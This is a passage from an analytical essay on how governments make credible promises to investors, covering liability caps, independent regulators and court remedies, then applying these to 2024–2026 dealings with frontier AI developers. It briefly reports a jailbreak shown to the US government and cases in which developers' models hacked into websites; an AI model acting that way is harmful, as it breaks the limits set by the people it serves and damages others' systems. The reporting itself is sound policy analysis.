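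The argument against capping liability is that it gives firms less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of damage, and a precaution costing 0.8 units a year would cut its annual probability from 3% to 2%. The precaution prevents an average of 1 unit of damage a year, so a firm that has to pay for all the damage will take it. A firm whose liability is capped at 40 units would save only 0.4 units a year, so it will not. But if the firm expects the government to lift the cap after such an accident, it will take the precaution. Doubt about whether the cap would last therefore reduces its harm to safety, though it also makes the cap less useful for attracting investment.

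Bankruptcy also limits liability, and no government can withdraw that limit after the accident. If a firm has assets of only 40, a cap of 40 changes nothing for the firm or its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists bankruptcy's limit on liability among several things that could make frontier AI developers take too little care, along with competition for market share and overconfident founders. He proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it didn't fund the research.

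Because such an insurer would pay for accidents, it would have a reason to demand precautions that a developer with capped liability would otherwise skip. Its owners would also have a stake in one another's safety, as reactor owners do under Price-Anderson. But Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

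## What do courts, contracts and independent agencies add to reputation?

A government that would like to break a promise may still keep it if an official with different aims makes the decision, or if a court would make the government pay for a breach. In the running example, the government gains 15 at once by breaking its promise. The future loss is 38 for a patient government and 11.8 for officials who care only about their own years in office. A legal or institutional protection helps if it reduces the immediate gain from a breach or increases the future loss. It can backfire if it reduces both.

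### Appointing somebody who is less tempted

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments put monetary policy in the hands of a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. This is an example of *delegation*, in which a government gives a decision to an independent body that has different aims and so is less tempted to break the government's promise. Levine and colleagues report that Rogoff got the idea from working at the Federal Reserve.

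In the inflation game, b is the weight that the policymaker puts on employment. Suppose the government's own weight is 1 and it appoints a banker with a lower one. People then expect average inflation of only bξu, because they know the banker has less to gain from a surprise. But the same banker also does less to protect jobs when a shock hits. If σ is the typical size of a shock, the government's average loss, judged by its own weight of 1, is

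(1 + b²ξ²) × [u² + σ²/(1 + bξ²)²]

The table uses the earlier values of ξ = 1 and u = 5, with shocks of typically 5 points.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Rise in unemployment after a 5-point shock | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, if nobody trusts it | 5% | 2.5 points | 62.5 |
| A banker with b = 0.31 | 1.5% | 3.8 points | 43.4 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation (b = 0) | 0% | 5 points | 50 |
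| A government that can commit itself | 0% | 2.5 points | 37.5 |

With these values, the best weight is 0.31. A stricter banker would bring inflation down further, but more people would lose their jobs in a recession. If shocks were larger, the government would want a banker whose views were closer to its own.

Levine and colleagues apply the same idea to utilities. Their regulator values each unit of profit α times as much as a unit of benefit to customers. A regulator who is free to choose sets a price of

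p = cαη / (α(η − 1) + 1)

where c is the running cost per unit and η measures how strongly demand responds to the price. If that price wouldn't cover the firm's remaining costs, the regulator has to allow a higher one. The prices below follow from the values that Levine and colleagues chose for their own illustration, including c = 1 and η = 1.1.

| Weight on profits (α) | Does the firm invest? | Price customers pay |
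|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No | 2.18 |
| 1.8 | No | 2.18 |
| 1.9 | Yes | 1.76 |
| 2.5 | Yes | 2.20 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 3.14 |

If the regulator's weight is 1.8, the firm still doesn't invest and customers gain nothing. At 1.9 they pay about a fifth less, and by 2.5 they pay slightly more than they would have without investment. Evans, Levine and Trillas (2006), in *Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation*, prove more generally that delegation helps only if the regulator favours the industry enough, but not too much. A government that is unsure of candidates' views has a reason to choose one who seems more favourable to the firm, because a regulator who is slightly too strict loses all the investment, while one who is slightly too generous raises the price only a little. Higher prices are therefore a likely cost of delegation in practice.

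Evans and colleagues also show that a governing party that takes donations from the firm can produce the same prices and investment as a pro-firm regulator, as long as enough voters know little about regulation. Customers who see a price that favors the firm therefore can't tell whether their regulator is protecting future investment or has been captured.

Levine and colleagues would rather give the regulator a legal duty than look for someone with the right preferences to appoint. Britain's Utilities Act 2000, for example, requires energy regulators to protect both existing and future consumers. A regulator can then justify prices that pay for future power lines without being especially sympathetic to shareholders.

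### Who stops the government from overruling the agency?

A government that can't be trusted to keep a price promise might also break its promise to leave the regulator alone. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, made this objection about central banks, arguing that if a government cannot bind itself, a contract with its central bank only relocates the problem. Levine and colleagues accept that this is the fundamental theoretical difficulty with Rogoff's proposal, and Evans and colleagues say they have "relocated the problem" with their own solution.

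One reply is that overruling an agency is difficult. A government may have to pass a law, dismiss a well-known official or win over a second chamber of parliament. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can slow such changes, make them less rewarding or block them. The European Central Bank is an extreme case, because its independence rests on a treaty that can be amended only if every member state agrees. *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* similarly argues that central bank independence is a more effective commitment in countries where several players in government hold a veto.

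But making the agency harder to overrule doesn't always make the original promise safer. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen, 1997) found that the cost of replacing a central banker improves outcomes when policy is already poor, but makes the best policy less credible. The running example suggests how this could happen. Suppose a protected agency keeps some investment coming even after firms stop trusting the government, so that lost trust costs only 0.7 a year instead of 2. The future loss falls from 38 to 13.3, and a patient government that would have kept its promise now breaks it unless overruling the agency costs at least 1.7.

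Economists still disagree about how far these costs can solve the problem. In *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, Driffill and Rotondi find that combining the cost of replacing a banker with suitable incentives for the banker lets impatient governments sustain zero inflation when they otherwise couldn't. Bilbiie (2006) agrees with McCallum and finds that such costs solve the problem completely only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the banker's contract. These positions are closer than they look, because a protection that falls short of the ideal policy may still be much better than none.

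In *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, Perino (2008) replies differently, accepting McCallum's premise. In his model, a government promises a firm a payment T if the firm completes a project. It can write the promise into law at a cost of c, and undoing it costs another c. If raising each unit of public money costs λ, the government keeps its promise only when λT is no larger than c. For instance, if λ is 1.25 and c is 10, firms can rely on a payment of up to 8.

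Perino assumes that protecting an official's independence costs the same as protecting a fixed payment. If everyone knows the right payment in advance, delegation adds nothing, as McCallum said. But if the project might turn out to be worth much less than expected, an official can lower the payment, which a fixed law can't do. The firm learns the project's value before it starts work, so it expects the lower payment and puts in less effort. Independence is then worth more than a fixed payment, so the government has reason to spend more on protecting it. This reply depends on the official sincerely taking account of the firm's effort even after the project is complete, which Perino assumes.

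Delegation could also help by making breaches easier to notice. In the running example, a patient government breaks its promise if firms notice only three in ten breaches, because its expected loss is only 11.4. If it has to dismiss the regulator before it can cut the price, firms will certainly notice, and the expected loss returns to 38. But a government can avoid a visible dismissal by quietly putting pressure on the regulator. Evans and colleagues describe Spain's energy regulator in the mid-2000s as having a sizeable budget but little independence, and critics complained that it had stopped reporting on companies' market power.

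Some governments openly overrule their agencies. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) cite recent events in Turkey and the United States as signs that central bank independence may be more fragile than economists once believed. Bodea and Garriga (2022), in *Central bank independence in Latin America*, argue that governments challenge a central bank more strongly as their preferences diverge from the bank's, and that procedural hurdles also affect how they challenge it. This complicates Rogoff's proposal, since the banker is useful only because the banker's preferences differ from the government's.

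### Do independent agencies attract investment?

Cambini and Rondi (2017), in *Independent Agencies, Political Interference, and Firm Investment*, found that utilities in the European Union invested more under independent regulators and that political interference weakened this effect. The theory predicts both findings, but countries don't adopt independent agencies at random. A government that already intended to treat investors fairly would have less to lose by creating one, and its utilities might have invested more anyway. The evidence on central banks has the same problem.

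European law reduces this problem a little, because the EU's gas and electricity directives oblige member states to set up regulators whether or not they want them. Governments still decide how much freedom those regulators have in practice. Levine and colleagues describe another approach, by Röller and Duso, which uses political conditions to predict how a country will regulate, then compares investment using that prediction instead of the actual regulation. This works only if those political conditions don't affect investment in any other way, which is hard to guarantee.

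Studies outside Europe often measure independence crudely. Wallsten studied 30 African and Latin American countries from 1984 to 1997 and found that telephone networks grew more when governments combined privatization with a separate regulator. But his measure didn't distinguish an independent regulator from one that took orders from a minister. Gual and Trillas built a much more detailed index of independence and, according to Evans and colleagues, found no robust effect.

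Besley and Coate compared American states, which share a legal system, and found that electricity prices were lower where voters elect the regulator but investment was higher where politicians appoint one. This fits the trade-off between investment and prices in the delegation model, because an appointed regulator is less exposed to pressure from angry customers. Governments can also secure investment without an independent regulator. Evans and colleagues report that Spain's government had long negotiated with electricity companies in private, and that investment was relatively high, though the system was inefficient.

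### Telephone companies in five countries

In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) asked which protections work in which countries. They compared telephone regulation in five countries that had private companies but very different courts and legislatures.

| Country | Protection for the company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | A law with a detailed pricing formula, which a divided legislature could not easily change | Investment grew quickly after privatization in the late 1980s |
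| Britain | A licence that the regulator could change only with the company's consent or after an inquiry by a second agency | The company kept investing after privatization in 1984 |
| Jamaica, 1966 to the mid-1970s | A commission with wide discretion over prices | The company and the commission fought over prices, and the state took over the company |
| Jamaica, from 1988 | A licence that guaranteed a return of 17.5% to 20% on shareholders' money | Investment grew quickly |
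| Philippines | Few effective limits on the president | Investment depended heavily on the company's political connections |
| Argentina | Rules that the president could change by decree | Buyers invested after 1990, but in return for high prices |

Levy and Spiller concluded that very different regulatory systems can work if rules limit what the regulator can do, those rules are hard to change, and somebody enforces them. Chile's legislature protected its pricing law from change. In Britain, a government with a majority can change a law quickly, so the licence mattered more. Jamaica's governments could also change laws easily, but a licence could protect investors because the courts were independent, with a final appeal to judges in London.

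The two periods in Jamaica are especially informative because the country kept the same courts while the rules changed. A commission modelled on American ones failed there, even though such commissions had attracted heavy investment in the United States. But the later licence also offered an unusually high return, so some of the new investment may have come for that return rather than because the promise was easier to believe.

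Later events in Argentina support Levy and Spiller's doubts about the country. In January 2002, during a financial collapse, the government ended the link between utility prices and the dollar, then let the peso lose most of its value. Utilities that had borrowed in dollars were left with prices in pesos.

Strict rules also have drawbacks. Chile's electricity system relied heavily on hydropower, and a severe drought in the late 1990s caused serious shortages that its detailed rules did not handle well. Levine and colleagues use cases like this to argue for giving regulators limited discretion, exercised in public view.

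### Promises that last until the next review

Many regulators fix a price for several years and promise not to change it before the next review. Such a promise is easier to keep than a permanent one because the government gives up less freedom. But it protects the firm less, especially if the firm's equipment lasts much longer than the time between reviews.

The model by Bouvard and Jullien, in which the regulator gets to revise the price cap at random dates, can show how long the interval has to be. Let r be the interest rate, d the share of equipment that wears out each year and λ the average number of revisions a year. Let M be the most that any customer would pay above running costs, divided by the yearly capital cost of serving one customer. A steady price that just covers costs can support enough equipment for everyone willing to pay it if

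M ≥ ((r + λ + d)/d)²

Below that level, the operator can sustain only a smaller network at this price, and if M is no larger than (r + λ + d)/d, it can't sustain any. With invented values of 9 for M and 5% for r, the results are:

| Equipment that wears out each year | Average interval needed to serve everyone | Average interval below which a steady price supports no investment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 years | 1.3 years |
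| 5% | 20 years | 2.9 years |

Halving the rate of wear triples the interval between reviews needed for full service. A five-year interval might therefore be nearly long enough for telephone equipment but far too short for buried cables. The model assumes that reviews happen at random dates, whereas most real reviews are scheduled. A fixed schedule gives the best protection to equipment installed just after a review. A firm that fears a price cut at the next review has a reason to postpone projects that come up in the year or two before it.

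The regulator must also resist reopening the decision early. In August 1994 the British electricity regulator announced new price limits for local distribution companies, which were supposed to last five years. A takeover battle then suggested that the companies were far more profitable than he had thought. He reopened the review in March 1995, just before the limits were due to begin, and ordered further cuts that July. He was arguably correcting an honest mistake, but investors learned that a regulator could reopen five-year limits within a year of announcing them.

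### What American courts do with a broken promise

A court can protect a firm by ordering the government to keep its promise or to pay for breaking it. Two Supreme Court cases show how much difference this makes.

| | *United States v. Winstar* (1996) | *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Savings banks that took over failing rivals could count an accounting asset towards their required capital | The government would cover part of the losses of insurers that sold plans on new health insurance exchanges |
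| Breach | A 1989 law sharply limited the use of that asset | Congress blocked the money that officials would have used to pay |
| Holding | The government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages | The law had created an obligation to pay, which Congress had not repealed |
| Remedy | Compensation, in an amount that later trials would decide | The insurers could sue for the unpaid money |

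*Winstar* arose from the savings bank crisis of the 1980s. The fund that insured deposits didn't have enough money to close every failing bank, so regulators persuaded healthier banks to take them over. A buyer might take on debts that exceeded the assets by hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators let the buyer record the difference as *goodwill*, an asset that exists only on paper, and count it towards the capital the buyer had to hold. They also let some buyers write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years. When Congress changed the rules, many banks suddenly had too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the case.

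The court didn't give the banks their old accounting treatment back. In an opinion that spoke for only some of the majority, Justice Souter interpreted the contracts as leaving Congress free to change the law, with the government bearing the cost if it did. The third bank, Glendale Federal, won about $909 million at trial. Appeals and a second trial reduced this to about $381 million, and the case was still in the courts in 2004, fifteen years after the law changed. Many other banks recovered little or nothing, often because they couldn't prove how much the breach had cost them.

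*Maine Community Health Options* concerned a temporary program that ran from 2014 to 2016, when insurers didn't yet know how sick their new customers would be. The Affordable Care Act said that the government "shall pay" insurers whose costs were well above what they had expected, and that unusually profitable insurers would pay in. The losses were much larger than the profits, which left the government more than $12 billion short. It paid only about an eighth of what it owed for the first year. Several small insurers had failed by the time the court ruled, eight to one, that the government had to honour the obligation.

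The government had promised the insurers money, so a later payment could give them almost exactly what they were owed, apart from the delay. The savings banks needed a rule to stay the same, and money years later couldn't reopen a closed bank. Similarly, no payment can make a company's leaked audit findings secret again. Stolt-Nielsen asked for a court order to stop its prosecution before it began, and the appeals court refused.

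Suppose that in the running example a court has a 70% chance of making the government repay the 15, but takes ten years to do it. For a patient government, the expected payment is worth about 6.3 today, so the temptation falls to 8.7. Officials who may leave office value the payment at only 2.2. Their temptation is still 12.8, more than their future loss of 11.8, so they break the promise. They would keep it only if the court made the government pay within about seven years. The prospect of a judgment may deter them even less than these figures imply, because federal court judgments are usually paid from a general government fund, not from the budget of the agency that broke the promise.

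Courts also can't help if the government won't pay, as investors with arbitration awards against Spain found. A firm first has to show that the government made a binding promise. Contracts and the words "shall pay" in a law were enough in these cases, but a speech or an agency's policy statement usually isn't.

### Revisions that outsiders can check

A promise with no exceptions can be hard to believe, because people can imagine an emergency in which the government would break it. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that appoints a strict central banker and can overrule the banker, but loses something by doing so. After a small shock, the government would lose more than it gained by overruling, so the banker keeps inflation low. After a large one, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. Levine and colleagues describe a simple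 version of this *escape clause*, with zero inflation after small shocks and a free choice after large ones. It improves on Rogoff's proposal because the government gets low inflation in normal years and more support for employment in a severe recession.

A regulator could promise not to change a price unless fuel costs rise by more than 30%. If fuel prices are published, firms can check whether costs rose that much, so they don't need to treat a permitted price change as a breach. The clause is less useful if the regulator decides whether the condition has been met. EPA's exception for an "imminent and substantial endangerment" has this weakness, because the agency that wants to impose the penalty also judges the danger.

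If no published number exists, someone else can verify the event. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a decision-maker who knows more than the party setting the rules but prefers higher actions than that party does. If verification costs little enough, the best arrangement lets the decision-maker act freely up to a limit and exceed it only after someone has verified the reasons.

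In the earlier example of hidden crises, a government averaged 1.9 a year if everyone could see the crises, and no more than about 1.15 if only the government could. An honest inspector who could verify whether a crisis was real would therefore be worth about 0.75 a year. Since a crisis came once in twenty years, the government could spend up to 15 on checking each one, provided it didn't waste money on false claims.

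### Should one government bind the next?

Anything that makes a promise harder to break also takes a choice away from later voters, who may have learned that a technology is more dangerous than it seemed or may want a different policy. This objection is especially strong if the public had no say in the original promise. Chile's pricing laws, which protected investors well, date from the military dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet.

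An elected government can also bind its successors for too low a price. In December 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to private investors for 75 years for about $1.15 billion. The city council approved the deal within days, and the city's inspector general later estimated that the meters were worth almost twice as much. The mayor who signed the lease left office in 2011, and most of the voters who will live under it had not been born when it was signed. If the city closes a street for a festival or removes parking spaces for a bus lane, it may have to compensate the company.

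But a government that can't bind itself can also leave later voters worse off, like the customers in the two-period example who paid 100 instead of 80. They would have wanted an earlier government to limit the regulator's discretion, even though they would later have been tempted to remove those limits.

Requiring the government to pay damages if it breaks a promise is one compromise, because a new government can still change course if it thinks the change is worth the cost. The damages have to be large enough to deter a government that only wants the firm's money, but small enough to allow a change that the public badly needs, and no single amount will always do both. If new evidence shows that a product is dangerous, a government with little money might leave it on sale to avoid compensating the manufacturer. This risk is smaller if the promise expires after a few years, or if it lets the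 government act without payment once an independent body confirms a danger. But these terms also give the firm less protection, so it will ask for a higher price or invest less.

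## What have governments promised frontier AI developers, and what have they done?

Governments want frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to let officials test new models, open their records to outside evaluators and report accidents. In exchange, the companies have received much less than the guaranteed return in Jamaica's telephone licence: voluntary agreements, an executive order, a one-page accord and guidance on an official website. These documents put few limits on what a government may do later.

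A government decision that hurts a developer breaks a promise only if it contradicts something the government promised. The government may instead have used a power it never gave up, or changed a policy it never promised to keep. The developer can easily call any of these a betrayal, and outsiders already have trouble telling an honest revision from a breach, so the exact words of each promise matter.

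### Testing models before release

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies would let the institute examine major new models before and after release, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities.

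CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the models' full capabilities. Officials from other parts of the government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

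A company can't take back this kind of disclosure. Yet the announcement doesn't promise to keep the results from regulators, prosecutors or export officials, and it offers no leniency to a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. Under EPA's Audit Policy, a company at least knows which part of the fine it will escape. The testing agreements may contain stricter terms, which would protect the companies that signed them but could do little for the government's wider reputation unless outsiders could see them.

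The program survived a change of administration and then grew, which is some evidence that the first two companies did not regret joining it. The renegotiation also shows how long such terms last. The government broke no promise, because both sides accepted the new terms, but a company might have found it hard to refuse a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

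In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. Anthropic barred customers from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the formal notice followed in early March.

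The designation comes from laws that let officials exclude suppliers who might sabotage government systems or spy on them. It can do much more damage than a cancelled contract, because defense contractors may also have to stop using the supplier's products in their military work.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses but argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. They also argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its models during an operation. Anthropic denied that it could do this and said the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public.

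Two courts reached different results that spring. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked both the president's instruction and the designation. She found that Anthropic would probably prove that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its speech. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

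The Pentagon had agreed to work within Anthropic's restrictions and then wanted different terms, which is a change of policy. Federal agencies can usually end a contract that no longer suits them, so the government had kept the power to drop Anthropic as a supplier. The designation is harder to classify, because the government had never promised not to use it against an American company but, if Judge Lin was right, had no lawful power to use it this way. This may worry developers more than a broken promise would, since even a careful reading of the contract would not have revealed the danger.

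The government also lost less cooperation than the theory of a boycott would suggest. In the running example, the government fears that all firms will stay away after a breach. Here, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's instruction. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court but didn't stop selling to the military.

### What the June order permits

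On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but put it off. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump disliked parts of the broader version and that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures had called him. The delay changed the terms in the industry's favor. Mondaq notes that an earlier plan contemplated a 90-day review, while the signed order provides for a review of up to 30 days.

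The full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Four of its provisions determine how much it protects a developer.

| Provision | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3(b) | Tells officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access, subject to "appropriate" confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements | What counts as appropriate, and whether an agency may use test results to enforce the law |
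| Section 3(c) | Denies that the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models | Whether the government could require approval under another law |
| Section 5(a) | Preserves the powers that agencies already have by law | How and when they will use those powers |
| Section 5(c) | Creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States | What a developer could do if officials ignored the order |

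California Insider quotes Sacks praising the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, but the text is weaker than that. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from citing this part of the order as their authority for mandatory approval. They would need another legal basis, which the order neither supplies nor rules out. A later law could require approval without contradicting the order.

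Nearly every executive order contains a clause like Section 5(c), so including it isn't a sign of bad faith, but it does mean that courts won't enforce the order's promises. A president can also revoke an order at any time. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. That relieved companies of a duty, but a future president could remove a protection just as quickly.

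The reference to confidentiality and use is the closest the order comes to a promise about audit findings. The order doesn't require officials to guarantee, for example, that test results will never reach a prosecutor, though they could have used the framework to do so. Mondaq found the order's protections unspecific even for model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It targets criminals, but it contains no exception for a developer that discovers during a test that its own model has broken into somebody's system.

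Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). They may have trusted the government, or they may have preferred a voluntary 30-day review to something stricter. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it builds, including secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Mondaq expects participation to be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that stays away risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny.

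### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a power that the order had left in place. It directed Anthropic, under export control law, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. As the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

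The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side:

- The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with the company before the launch, spending thousands of hours in total on attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.
- The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
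- The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor weaknesses that people already knew about and that other public models could also find.
- If the government applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new frontier model.

The government lifted the directive on June 30, after eighteen days. This is equally consistent with Anthropic's view that the episode was a misunderstanding and with the government having had a real concern that it dropped once the company had dealt with the problem. Officials may also have known about threats that they could not describe in a letter. Anthropic's account is detailed, but a company whose product has just come off the market has a strong incentive to make the evidence against it seem weak.

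On the public record, the government issued the directive under a power it had never given up. No published document promised that a model would stay on sale if it was tested first, and the June order expressly preserved existing powers. American export law already treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), nevertheless called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. A developer that had relied on Sacks's reading of the order might well have felt misled.

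Anthropic believed that the jailbreak had reached the government separately from the joint tests. It doesn't claim that the government found the weakness in the tests and then used it against the company that had allowed them, which would have been closer to hold-up. But the episode weakens the case for volunteering, because weeks of joint testing evidently did not get the company a letter with specific reasons, or time to answer them before it had to withdraw the models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also normally administers export controls of this kind, so developers can't assume that the people who test their models work far from the people who restrict them.

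Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would also make a government promise easier to judge, since companies could compare each decision with the stated grounds for it.

### An accord with few promises from the government

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to stop the models from hacking into systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator would check that the controls worked, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

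Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review found no legal duty in it, no penalties and no agency in charge. The companies choose and pay their own auditors and don't have to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no single method of testing.

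The accord goes into detail about companies but hardly mentions what the government will do. It doesn't promise confidentiality for the auditors' reports or leniency for a company that finds a fault in its own controls. It also doesn't promise that the arrangement will stay voluntary, so Congress could make the audits compulsory without Trump breaking the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a sentence suggesting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

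A company might face legal consequences for ignoring its commitments, although the National Law Review thinks it would not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has for decades treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as having deceived its customers. It could make the same argument against a developer that announces independent audits and then doesn't hold them. Consumer protection law, which the accord never mentions, might therefore bind the companies to it a little, while the government is not bound.

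### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The public learned the next day that the FTC was already investigating the developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that an official had confirmed the investigation. It had begun in the summer, so another part of the same government was already investigating some of the companies when they signed the accord. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) also drew attention to the timing.

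On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents. They covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and came after several cases in which the companies' models had hacked into websites, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages for each company, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

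Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thought the new demand appeared to confirm this. The evidence is mixed. The FTC named only Anthropic as a target of demands for testimony, but OpenAI had received the same kind of document demand, and an FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had to testify too. Companies that sell shares to the public also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of.

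The investigation broke no promise either. The accord did not mention the FTC, and Congress gave the agency its powers long before anyone trained a frontier model. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, so the two efforts were not entirely separate. Even a federal promise might not have protected the developers. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and the White House can't make promises on their behalf.

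What the FTC wants from METR matters more for the future of audits. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sometimes with access to a developer's internal records. Capelouto and Gold describe it as one of the subjects of the investigation. It is unclear whether the agency suspects METR of anything or only wants its evidence. Reports from October name only Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients of the document demands. CBS News adds that demands to third parties would follow, but doesn't name METR. So the reports suggest that the FTC took an interest in METR, but they don't show that it had demanded any of METR's records by then.

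If the FTC demanded documents from METR, a developer's confidentiality agreement with METR would probably not stop it, because a private contract doesn't normally override a legal demand. METR also couldn't protect a developer by removing its name, as NASA does for pilots, because there are so few developers. Federal law requires the FTC to keep documents it obtains this way confidential, with exceptions that include requests from Congress and other law enforcement agencies. The law doesn't stop the FTC from using the documents in a case against the developer.

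### Europe's year of leniency

The European Commission made a more specific promise to developers of general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act began to apply to them in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice published that July showed them how to comply. The Commission said that for the first year, if developers signed the code but did not carry out all of it immediately, its AI Office would assume they were acting in good faith and help them comply, rather than treat them as having broken their commitments. From August 2, 2026, the Commission would enforce the law in full, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever was higher.

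Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

The promise appeared in published guidance, not in the act itself. A signatory might still have some protection in court, because EU law sometimes lets people hold an institution to a precise assurance they relied on. An assurance about "good faith" may not be precise enough, but it gives a developer a stronger argument than the American order does, because that order disclaims any enforceable right.

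The Commission's restraint in the first year is almost no evidence that it keeps its word, because the law gave it no power to fine these developers until August 2026. The end of the leniency wasn't a breach either, since the Commission had announced the date at the start. Its promise will be tested if it examines a model and finds a failure from the first year, because it could then fine the developer for something it had said it would overlook. Commission cases against large technology companies usually take years, so the period from August to early December 2026 was too short to show how it would behave.

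The EU did reverse itself on another part of the act, and in companies' favor. In July 2025, when businesses were asking for more time, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. That November the Commission proposed one. The resulting law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
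| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, so the Commission had a respectable reason for changing its mind. But a company that had believed the spokesman and spent money on complying early was worse off than a competitor that had ignored him, just as people who ignored the government came out ahead in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. The next time the Commission announces a firm deadline, more companies will be tempted to wait.

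This delay did not remove the separate duties for general-purpose models, so it gives frontier developers only indirect evidence about the Commission. It shows that a deadline can move under industry pressure, but not whether a promise of leniency would survive public pressure after an accident.

### Did developers cooperate less afterwards?

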